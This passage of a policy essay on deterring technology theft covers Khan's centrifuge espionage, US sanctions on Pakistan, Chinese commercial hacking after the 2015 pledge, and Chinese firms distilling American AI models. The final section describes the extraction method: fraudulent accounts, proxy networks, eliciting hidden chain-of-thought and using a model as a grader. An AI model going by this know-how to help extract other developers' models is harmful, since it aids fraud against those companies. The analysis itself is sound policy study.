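In December 1971 Pakistan lost a two-week war with India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. The next month its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's nuclear scientists in Multan and reportedly told them to build a bomb within three years, whatever it took. *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (Perkovich, 2006) explains that the bomb promised to offset India's greater strength and give Bhutto a counterweight to Pakistan's army.

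Bhutto had worried about an Indian bomb since 1964, when the head of India's atomic energy commission said on the radio that such weapons could protect a state from a much stronger one. In 1965 Bhutto told a British journalist that if India got the bomb, Pakistanis would get their own even if they had to eat grass. India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, made Pakistan's existing program more urgent. It also made the program harder to carry out, because the countries that sold nuclear technology began to tighten their export controls.

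According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents, senior Pakistani officials in the late 1970s saw a nuclear capability as a matter of national survival. Their conduct over the next twenty years suggests they believed this, though they also had an obvious reason to say it to American diplomats.

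### What Khan took

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, which leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them. At these speeds a small fault in the balance, the bearings or the metal will wreck the machine, so a country that starts from nothing can expect years of failures.

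Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had formed a consortium, URENCO, to develop centrifuge technology. In May 1972 Khan, a metallurgist who had studied in Europe, took a job with FDO, a subcontractor of the Dutch partner. Laufer (2005) reports in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent.

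*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes several Dutch mistakes. Khan's clearance did not cover secret URENCO documents, but his superiors gave him some because of a misunderstanding. The Dutch later cleared him for secret work without telling the consortium's joint commission, which had to approve anyone from outside the three member countries. They also let him take documents home, where his wife helped him translate them.

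In September 1974, four months after India's test, Khan wrote to Bhutto offering his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and he had them to himself for 16 days. In December he met Bhutto. British officials saw no grounds to believe that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975, but his letter to Bhutto suggests that he was already doing so in the last months of 1974.

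Khan also asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings. In October 1975, as Dutch suspicions grew, FDO moved him away from enrichment work. On December 15 he left abruptly for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

Khan ran some risk of imprisonment in the Netherlands, but the Pakistani state risked little by accepting what he offered. Congress passed the first of the American sanctions laws in 1976, after he had returned to Pakistan, so those laws could not have deterred the theft, only Pakistan's use of the stolen designs.

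### How much the designs helped

On April 4, 1978, a little over two years after Khan left the Netherlands, his laboratory enriched uranium for the first time. According to Laufer, it used a machine adapted from the German G-1. The Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade (2005), citing the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*, reported that know-how from a later Dutch centrifuge program had also reached Pakistan.

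The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan had to buy many of the parts abroad. It ordered 6,200 steel tubes, along with inverters, which control the centrifuges' motors. A Pakistani embassy official was already asking a Dutch company for inverters in August 1975, while Khan still worked at FDO.

American intelligence analysts had assumed that Pakistan would make its bomb from plutonium, and the United States discovered the centrifuge project only in 1978, after British customs officers noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases. The United States and Britain then ran a secret diplomatic campaign to block further sales (National Security Archive, 2011). This was deterrence by denial, but it came late. Britain moved too slowly to stop the export of the inverters, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to make their own.

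Denial worked better against the plutonium program, which depended on buying a French plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. France canceled the sale in August 1978, partly because of American pressure, but by then the stolen designs had given Pakistan another way to make bomb fuel.

In 1974 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan could not have a bomb before 1980, and then only with extensive foreign help. The theft provided much of that help, so it was probably worth more to Pakistan than the two or three years that Holloway thought espionage had saved the Soviet Union. But the theft alone did not give Pakistan a bomb. Khan obtained a Chinese weapon design in the early 1980s, and Perkovich dates Pakistan's first basic nuclear capability to 1987.

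### The Dutch case against Khan

In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 he won an appeal because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not retry him, since they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken there.

According to Laufer, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. In the mid-1980s, Khan began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed and offering the surplus abroad. Despite the surveillance, Western intelligence services apparently missed this change completely. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and probably North Korea.

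Khan never served his sentence, though the Dutch forced a security officer to retire for not telling the joint commission about him. In Pakistan he ran his own laboratory, which the president renamed after him in 1981. After he confessed on television in 2004 to selling nuclear technology, President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, but the government kept him under house arrest.

### American sanctions, 1977–2001

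The United States used three laws against Pakistan's nuclear program, and each punished a later stage of building a bomb.

| Law | What it punished | Imposed on Pakistan | Waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment (1976) | Importing enrichment equipment without international safeguards | April 1979 | 1981 |
| Pressler amendment (1985) | Possessing a nuclear explosive device | 1990 | September 2001 |
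| Glenn amendment (1977, revised 1994) | Testing a nuclear device | May 1998 | In stages, 1998 to September 2001 |

The United States had also sanctioned Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, during the dispute over the French plant. In March 1979, after the discovery of the centrifuge project, the American diplomat Warren Christopher sternly warned General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto. Pakistan's foreign minister called the warning an ultimatum. In April the United States cut off economic and military aid.

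A memorandum published by the National Security Archive shows that American officials agreed that ending aid would hurt the American position around the Persian Gulf and do nothing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), a history of American policy, the political scientist Nicholas Miller explains that Pakistan could ignore the cut-off because in the late 1970s it did not depend heavily on the United States and had little to lose.

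In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for the resistance. President Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now believed Washington had accepted that Pakistan would get the bomb. Congress waived the Symington amendment in 1981, and American military aid to Pakistan became the third-largest, after aid to Israel and Egypt, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001).

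Pakistan now had a great deal to lose, but the United States had stopped threatening to take it away. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes how General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, secretly visited Zia in July 1982 and confronted him with intelligence about Pakistan's illicit purchases. Publicity about those purchases could have endangered the aid, which Washington also wanted to protect. According to an American arms control official cited in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015), the State Department may have influenced the outcome of a Pakistani man's trial for nuclear smuggling, for fear of upsetting Pakistan.

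The Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, was less strict than it looked. Perkovich writes that the Reagan administration encouraged it to head off harsher sanctions. Presidents kept certifying through 1989, though some of their own officials were uncomfortable because they thought the intelligence was being twisted. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify. Pakistan had acquired its basic nuclear capability three years earlier. The United States then froze an order for 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had partly paid for.

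On May 11 and 13, 1998, India tested nuclear weapons, and President Clinton immediately imposed the Glenn sanctions. These ended most American aid, arms sales and government credit to India, barred American banks from lending to its government, and required the United States to oppose most international loans to it. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001) explains that the president could delay the sanctions briefly but could not waive them on his own. Pakistan's leaders could see exactly what sanctions a test would bring, and it would be obvious who had carried it out. They still began testing on May 28, and Clinton sanctioned Pakistan two days later.

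The United States soon began easing the sanctions. On July 14 a new law exempted farm credits, in time for American farmers to bid on a Pakistani order for 365,000 tons of wheat before it closed the next day. (Washington shelved penalties for trade reasons again in 2025 and 2026.) Later that month the administration said it would not oppose talks on an International Monetary Fund loan to Pakistan, and in December Clinton lifted the ban on bank lending until the following October. On September 22, 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions because he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, as Carter and Reagan had.

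### Survival at stake, and uneven enforcement

Pakistan's decision to test is good evidence that a certain but limited penalty may not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. In the thief's condition, a and r were close to 1, but C was still too small. Pakistan may also have expected Washington to waive the sanctions when it next needed Pakistan's help, as it had in 1981, which would have made C even smaller.

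Pakistan's leaders also accepted the risk of a military attack. In 1979 India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, said that if Pakistan were ready to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in the mid-1980s American officials were still worried that India might attack. Pakistan continued its nuclear program, though it may have doubted that India would strike.

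The case is much less useful for judging whether heavy sanctions could have stopped the program. Pakistan had little to lose when the United States cut off aid in 1979. In the 1980s, when it had the most to lose, the United States kept waiving the penalty. The sanctions imposed in 1990 lasted eleven years, but they required Pakistan to give up a capability it already had, which is much harder than not acquiring one. Nobody knows what Zia would have done if Reagan had made all aid depend on shutting down the centrifuges.

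The United States backed down because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, not because the stolen technology had made Pakistan too dangerous to punish. It might have done the same if the stakes of the theft had been much lower. Thomas Cavanna, who studied declassified American records, found that leaders of both parties put nonproliferation second whenever it conflicted with their other strategic goals in South Asia. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller 2015) disputes accounts in which the United States did little, showing that it tried to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, to prevent testing and further weapons development.

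American pressure may have helped keep Pakistan from testing a bomb. Miller writes that in the 1980s the only credible American threat was to cut off aid if Pakistan tested one, and Pakistan did not. But Pakistan also held off for most of the 1990s, after it had lost most of its aid, so the threat cannot be the whole explanation.

### Miller's study of sanctions that never had to be imposed

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller asked whether cases like Pakistan's give a misleading picture of how well sanctions work. He argued that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear program. If the threat is credible, most states that depend on the United States will not start one. The states that go ahead will mostly be those that can withstand sanctions, so sanctions will usually fail once the United States imposes them.

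Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested this with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He treated the late 1970s as the turning point because Congress had by then written the penalties into law and the United States had begun to impose them regularly. He found that after that point, states with closer economic and security ties to the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but sanctions did not stop programs already under way. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterward.

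In his later book, Miller counted only three successes in 22 cases of sanctions against existing programs. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), compared this count to judging speeding fines by the number of tickets the police write, without counting the drivers who slowed down.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 20 states want the bomb and 14 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 12 of those 14. The other eight states go ahead, and sanctions later stop one of them. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in eight, or 12.5%, even though American policy stopped 13 of the 20 states, or 65%.

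South Korea and Taiwan are the most relevant cases for decisive stakes, because both faced neighbors that threatened their existence. Both had started their nuclear programs before the American sanctions laws of the 1970s, so they had not expected sanctions, and both gave in to American pressure. Pakistan had also started early and underestimated the risk of sanctions, but it relied less on the United States and did not give in. South Korea and Taiwan counted on American protection, and losing it could have put them in more danger than going without a bomb. A state may therefore yield even when it believes its survival is at stake, if the country threatening to punish it can take away something else it needs to survive.

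Other explanations could also fit the statistics. States under American protection may have less need for a bomb, although that would have been true before the late 1970s as well. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, pointed out that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time to restrict sales, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the sanctions. Some of the decline that Miller attributes to the threat of punishment may be due to denial.

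In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), Miller expected the United States to keep its hold over Japan and South Korea, which rely on it for security, but warned that sanctions were losing their force against adversaries such as Iran. In a contest between great powers, the likely thief is an adversary. Miller also argued in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States had weakened its own threats by punishing countries even after they had limited their nuclear programs, which is consistent with Schelling's point that a punishment must be avoidable.

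### Thefts that never happened

Miller studied nuclear programs rather than theft, but the same selection problem affects judgments based on famous thefts. If a government considers stealing a design and decides that the risk is too great, there is usually no trial, defector or scandal to record it. The atomic spies and Khan are famous because nothing deterred them, so a list of such cases will make deterrence look weaker than it is.

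The list also omits thefts that nobody discovered, a gap that works in the opposite direction. Historians cannot tell which gap is larger. Miller avoided this problem because he knew which countries existed, roughly how much each depended on the United States, and which had started nuclear programs. To study theft the same way, a researcher would need to know which governments had the chance to steal a technology and which did so without getting caught.

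## Chinese commercial hacking and the 2015 agreement

Chinese hacking of American companies is better documented than the nuclear thefts because a security firm counted intrusions each month before and after the United States threatened to punish them.

Between 2014 and 2018 Washington used criminal charges, the threat of sanctions and an international norm against Chinese commercial hacking. Much of what the hackers took had commercial value but would not have decided a contest between great powers, so the case mainly shows what these tools can do when the stakes are moderate.

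### The indictment of May 2014

On May 19, 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers in Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, with hacking five companies and a steelworkers' union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts against each man and says the United States had never before charged known state actors with hacking.

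According to the indictment, one officer stole the pipework design for a nuclear plant from Westinghouse, which was building four such plants in China. He later took its executives' emails about a Chinese state-owned company. Another officer stole thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its production costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. The unit also assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including building a secret database on the iron and steel industries. This is unusually direct evidence that military hackers were working for businesses.

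The most serious charge carried up to 15 years in prison, but the officers could avoid arrest by staying in China. A month later, at America's request, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese national in the aerospace business who had helped military hackers find files on the C-17 cargo plane and the F-35 fighter. Unlike the five officers, he was in custody. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American charges against foreign hackers, cites later reporting that Chinese officials saw his arrest as even more significant than the officers' indictment.

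### The threat of sanctions and the pledge

On April 1, 2015, President Obama signed *Executive Order 13694* (2015), which allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of those behind major cyberattacks and barred them from the country. It also applied to anyone who knowingly received or used stolen trade secrets for commercial advantage. Unlike an indictment, these sanctions could hurt the company that profited as well as the hacker. In the thief's condition, they could lower V as well as raise C, because a stolen secret is worth less to a firm that may lose its American business by using it.

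In August 2015, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's first state visit, Hackett (2015) reported in *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* that the administration was considering "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith was skeptical, writing in Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue* that officials had threatened such sanctions for years and had done little.

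The Chinese government seems to have taken the threat seriously. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington for four days of talks. The talks ended with an all-night meeting and a reported breakthrough, after which American officials put the sanctions on hold to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit", according to Fortune (2015). China had also reportedly arrested a few hackers at America's request. But Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, noted that China did not publicize the arrests and the American government did not confirm them. Outside experts thought the men had supplied the PLA with malware but were not its own hackers.

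On September 25 the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for the commercial benefit of its companies, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). The two countries also set up a hotline and twice-yearly talks on cybercrime. The pledge was not legally binding and set no penalty, but Obama kept the April order in reserve. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said the question now was, "are words followed by actions?"

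China soon made a similar promise to Britain, and in November the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed the norm. Segal thought the sanctions threat seemed to have worked, though he wondered whether China had made the promise only to protect the summit. The threat probably helped produce the pledge. But a promise with no penalty attached is easy to make, so what the hackers did next is more important evidence.

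### What happened to the hacking

The best numbers come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security firm that investigated break-ins for its clients. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 network break-ins by these groups, 182 of them in the United States.

FireEye's monthly count of Chinese intrusions fell from over 70 in April 2014 to under five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. McClatchy (2018) reported that the count was already below 30 in the months before Xi and Obama met. If these figures are right, the monthly count had fallen by at least 40 before China promised anything. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit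 and thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity.

These figures cover only the break-ins FireEye could see, mostly on its own customers' networks. The count would also have fallen if hackers had learned to hide better. Companies that removed intruders sooner would have lowered it too, because FireEye counted the break-ins active each month, and one break-in could last many months.

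In late 2015 Bill Evanina, the top American counterintelligence official, said he had seen "no indication" from companies that anything had changed. But by June 2016 private security executives and government advisers were saying that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers began to report that trade secret theft was increasing again. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to hack American companies, and the administration used the accusation to justify tariffs. Two cybersecurity experts, James Lewis and former State Department cyber coordinator Christopher Painter, disagreed in Inside Cybersecurity. Lewis said most people thought the 2015 agreement was holding.

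American intelligence agencies took a position between these two. In July 2018 they reported that Chinese activity was continuing, but at lower volumes than before the pledge. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* pointed this out after a newspaper had made the finding sound worse. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Bloomberg reported that he had seen a resurgence over the previous year, though he also told Reuters that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. Together, these accounts suggest that hacking fell sharply for two or three years and then partly recovered.

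### The charges of 2017 and 2018

The hackers had also changed their methods by 2018. That December, the United States charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom prosecutors linked to China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. They allegedly belonged to APT10, a group that had spent years breaking into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. One such break-in can give hackers access to many clients, so a count of intrusions could fall even while the hackers reached more secrets.

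This was the first time the United States formally accused China of breaking the pledge. Twelve allies condemned China, and the UK government said parts of the Chinese state had also broken their promise to Britain. Prosecutors had been more cautious in November 2017, when they charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking that continued until May 2017. The prosecutors did not allege that the Chinese government was involved, although researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security.

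In October 2018 the United States charged two of the ministry's officers and a group of hackers with stealing aircraft engine designs between 2010 and 2015. The same month, Belgium extradited another officer, Yanjun Xu, on charges of stealing aviation secrets. The pledge did not cover his alleged crimes, because they did not involve hacking.

The threat of sanctions had seemed so effective in 2015, but Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, noted that the United States had never used its cyber sanctions against China for commercial theft, although it had used them against Iran, North Korea and Russia. They cited a report that officials had proposed financial sanctions to accompany the APT10 charges and that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had blocked them to protect trade talks. As with Pakistan in the 1980s, Washington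 had the evidence and the legal power to punish but gave priority to another goal.

### Why the hacking fell

The timing fits American pressure quite well, since the decline began within weeks of the indictment and Su Bin's arrest. Public exposure alone had not reduced the intrusions. FireEye's February 2013 report on a group it called APT1 had identified Unit 61398 and described its methods in detail, but 14 months later the intrusion count was still near its peak. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying, which began in spring 2013, may have weakened the report's effect by making it harder for Washington to complain.

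But Xi was reorganizing the military over the same period. In February 2014 he took charge of a new leading group on internet security, and at the end of 2015 he put the PLA's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force. He was also pursuing an anti-corruption campaign and, according to CSIS, an American think tank, cracked down on what appeared to be PLA units stealing commercial technology for personal gain. If soldiers had been selling secrets for their own profit, Xi had reason to stop them even without US pressure.

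Another possibility is that hackers who were harder to catch took over the work. Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that the 2014 indictment had led China to shift much of the hacking from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that Beijing had always meant to continue stealing and "just intended to stop getting caught". If so, the indictment changed Chinese behavior without deterring theft, and may have left the United States facing more capable thieves.

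FireEye's evidence only partly supports this. FireEye found no coordinated change in tactics across the groups it followed. One group replaced most of its tools after a report exposed an important one, but another made no changes. A third seems to have stopped targeting organizations in the United States and moved on to Taiwan, India and Japan. The Chinese groups also included contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, so one explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

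FireEye attributed the decline in hacking to Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, but did not estimate how much each contributed. It probably could not have, because the reforms and the pressure came at nearly the same time and may have reinforced each other. A leader who already wanted control over his hackers would have found it easier to give up thefts that brought him little and were causing trouble with Washington.

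The renewed rise in theft in 2017 and 2018 is just as hard to explain. It could have happened because China had concluded that the sanctions would never come, because the Ministry of State Security had finished taking over the hacking, or because relations were getting worse. The tariffs cannot have started it, since researchers were already reporting more theft before the first round.

### Does indicting foreign officers deter anything?

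Goldsmith and Robert Williams called the indictments "a magnificent failure". They argued that China was gaining billions of dollars from hacking, while the charges caused it only some embarrassment and limited a few officers' travel. Even if hacking fell after the pledge, they thought better concealment and Xi's own reforms were the more likely reasons. They also argued that the policy could do harm, because a government that announces huge losses but punishes almost nobody looks defenseless to other potential attackers. After charges over another large data breach in 2020, Williams wrote for Brookings that state-sponsored theft had still not meaningfully diminished.

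Hinck and Maurer counted 24 cases between 2014 and 2019 in which American prosecutors charged people suspected of hacking or running influence operations for foreign states. The authorities had arrested only 6% of the 93 people involved, or about six.

The best evidence on the other side comes from 2014 and 2015, when charges, an arrest and a threat of sanctions led to a pledge from China's president. Lewis said in November 2015 that the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China". John Carlin, the Justice Department official who led the effort, later wrote that Su Bin's case had a large impact on Chinese thinking, though Carlin had an obvious interest in believing this.

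Hinck and Maurer accepted that the charges had not hurt America's adversaries enough to make them stop, and they did not claim that charges deter states on their own. But they thought charges could make hacking more difficult. A charged hacker cannot safely visit any country that might extradite him, and an intelligence service may not want to employ someone whose name and methods are public. Boyusec closed within about a month of the charges against its employees. Charges also give allies detailed evidence to justify joining in, as the twelve countries did in 2018.

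The two sides therefore agree that indictments alone did not stop the Chinese state. The effects that Hinck and Maurer describe work mostly through denial. Indictments can also make sanctions more credible by proving that the United States knows who is responsible, which may be how they helped in 2015. In 2018, Mnuchin blocked the sanctions and the indictments went ahead without them, so China could reasonably conclude that it would face nothing worse.

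### What the pledge left out

The pledge banned theft only when a government intended it to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It did not ban spying for national security. The United States wanted this distinction because it also spies on foreign governments and intended to continue. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) wrote in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that China appeared to be accepting the distinction for the first time.

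American officials distinguished commercial theft from ordinary espionage even when the espionage harmed the United States. Earlier in 2015 they had discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles security clearances. They suspected China but treated the theft as ordinary espionage between states. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said he "kind of" saluted the hackers. The theft of F-35 files in Su Bin's case would also fall outside the pledge if its purpose was military, though it was still a crime under American law. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying operation against American telephone networks years later, fell outside the pledge too.

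Because the agreement's test is intent, stealing the same file may or may not violate it. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which both a company and an air force can use, and said that nobody could classify such a theft without knowing who used the data. It described ten intrusions or groups of intrusions into companies from the months around and after the pledge. Five involved navigation software, aerospace or American military projects, and another involved semiconductor manufacturers. China could have defended most of these as national security work.

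CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) described the result as a gray zone. Christopher Porter, an intelligence strategist at FireEye, told Politico reporter Geller that the agreement had worked but had set "a narrow norm" that Beijing kept working around. American officials also blurred the line between commercial and security theft. In late 2018 the FBI's head of counterintelligence testified that China's economic theft was helping it replace the United States as the world's superpower. If commercial success brings national power, a government can describe almost any theft of advanced technology as a matter of security.

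The pledge is particularly hard to apply to a frontier AI model. Chinese hackers would break it if they stole a model so that a Chinese company could sell it, but probably not if they stole one for military planning, for cyberattacks, or to learn how far ahead the Americans were. A government that thought the model would be decisive would want it for all of these purposes, and could truthfully say that security was the main one.

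The April 2015 order would cover somewhat more than the pledge, because it also applies when a "commercial entity" knowingly uses stolen trade secrets, whatever the purpose. It could therefore cover a Chinese AI company that ran a stolen model for the army, provided the Treasury judged the theft a significant threat. That clause would be harder to apply to an army laboratory that ran the model itself.

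So the norm would probably fail to protect such a model even if China fully kept its promise. Rising stakes matter partly because they move a technology out of the category the norm protects, which can happen without a state becoming more willing to break its word. CSIS found that Chinese espionage already served strategic aims more than it had in the past, when commercial motives were often just as important. The norm may therefore have been covering a shrinking share of the theft.

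The norm also weakened for the ordinary commercial theft it was meant to stop. The United States and Britain accused APT10 of stealing commercial secrets that the pledge plainly covered and that nobody thought decisive, so high stakes cannot explain the failure. The pledge carried no penalty, and when China broke it, the United States had gone three years without using the one sanction that seemed to worry China.

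Washington could try to negotiate a wider norm that also protected strategic technology. But it would have to stop hacking Chinese laboratories for the same kind of information, and it would most want to hack them when it feared that China was ahead. The pledge also applied only to hacking, so a thief could avoid it by recruiting someone inside the company. China had long done this through the Thousand Talents Program, which recruited scientists and engineers working abroad, 600 of them at American companies. According to ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), China continued this kind of recruitment in secret after American investigators exposed the program as a channel for espionage.

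## The copying of American AI models, 2024–2026

China's 2015 pledge covered hacking, but the Chinese companies copying American AI models by late 2024 did not need to hack anyone. They signed up as customers, often under false names, asked the models millions of questions and trained their own models on the answers. This method, which AI developers call distillation, copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights.

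American officials have called the copying a threat to national security, named the companies they hold responsible and threatened to punish them. The case therefore shows how the United States has responded when a rival took frontier AI technology, although stealing the models' weights would have given the rival much more.

### How the copying works

Developers routinely distill their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large one. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to exploit someone else's stronger model. A developer can use it to write new training material, or to remove errors and duplicates from existing data. The developer can also get the model to reveal its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that American companies usually hide, and train on that. Finally, the stronger model can serve as a grader in reinforcement learning,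 where a model attempts problems and learns from the rewards it receives. Only a capable grader can judge a long task, such as converting a large program into another programming language.

Chinese developers get around the American companies' geographic restrictions by buying access through cloud providers, services that pass requests on to many models, and a gray market of proxies known as transfer stations. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the copying among unrelated requests. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

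### What the companies took

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six developers of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

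| Developer | Period | What the agencies reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Copied reasoning and specialized skills from all four model families to train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Copied Claude and GPT-5 to improve software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation |
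| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Copied Claude and Gemini to improve M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Copied Claude and GPT models to improve coding and agentic functions in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and data from Claude Opus |

The agencies wrote that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". Knowing about the campaigns is much less than ordering or paying for them, and the agencies were not certain even of that knowledge. On this evidence, companies carried out the theft, and the Chinese state probably knew about it and stood to benefit.

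Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either existed. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. The error does not clear DeepSeek, since American companies had already made their own reports of its copying, but attribution also has to persuade other governments, and the error could make that harder.

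In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated about 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that by September Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone.

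Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compared this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that the research group Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek used to refine R1, and concluded that copying on this scale would help Chinese developers a great deal. That may be true of MiniMax, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. By Lambert's method, its share comes to between about 1 and 4 billion tokens, fewer than it used to refine R1. DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI, but the Claude figures alone do not show that copying explains its success.

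Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure how much they gained from copying. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026), a former State Department adviser on China, thinks many people in Washington exaggerate the gain. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, and expects that ending the copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

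### Whether distillation is theft

A bill before Congress has "model theft" in its title, but the legal case for calling distillation theft is weak. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that a distiller never enters the developer's internal systems and sees only the answers returned through the public interface. Copyright does not help the developer, because the distiller does not copy its code, and under American law an AI system cannot be the author of its answers. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a company that sells answers to anyone with an account will struggle to argue that they are secret.

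Most distillers break the developer's terms of service. That alone is usually not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law concerns what a user may access, not why. But using a false identity to get back in after a ban might be a crime. Sokhansanj therefore sees the wrongdoing in how the companies gained access, and wants policy to focus on that.

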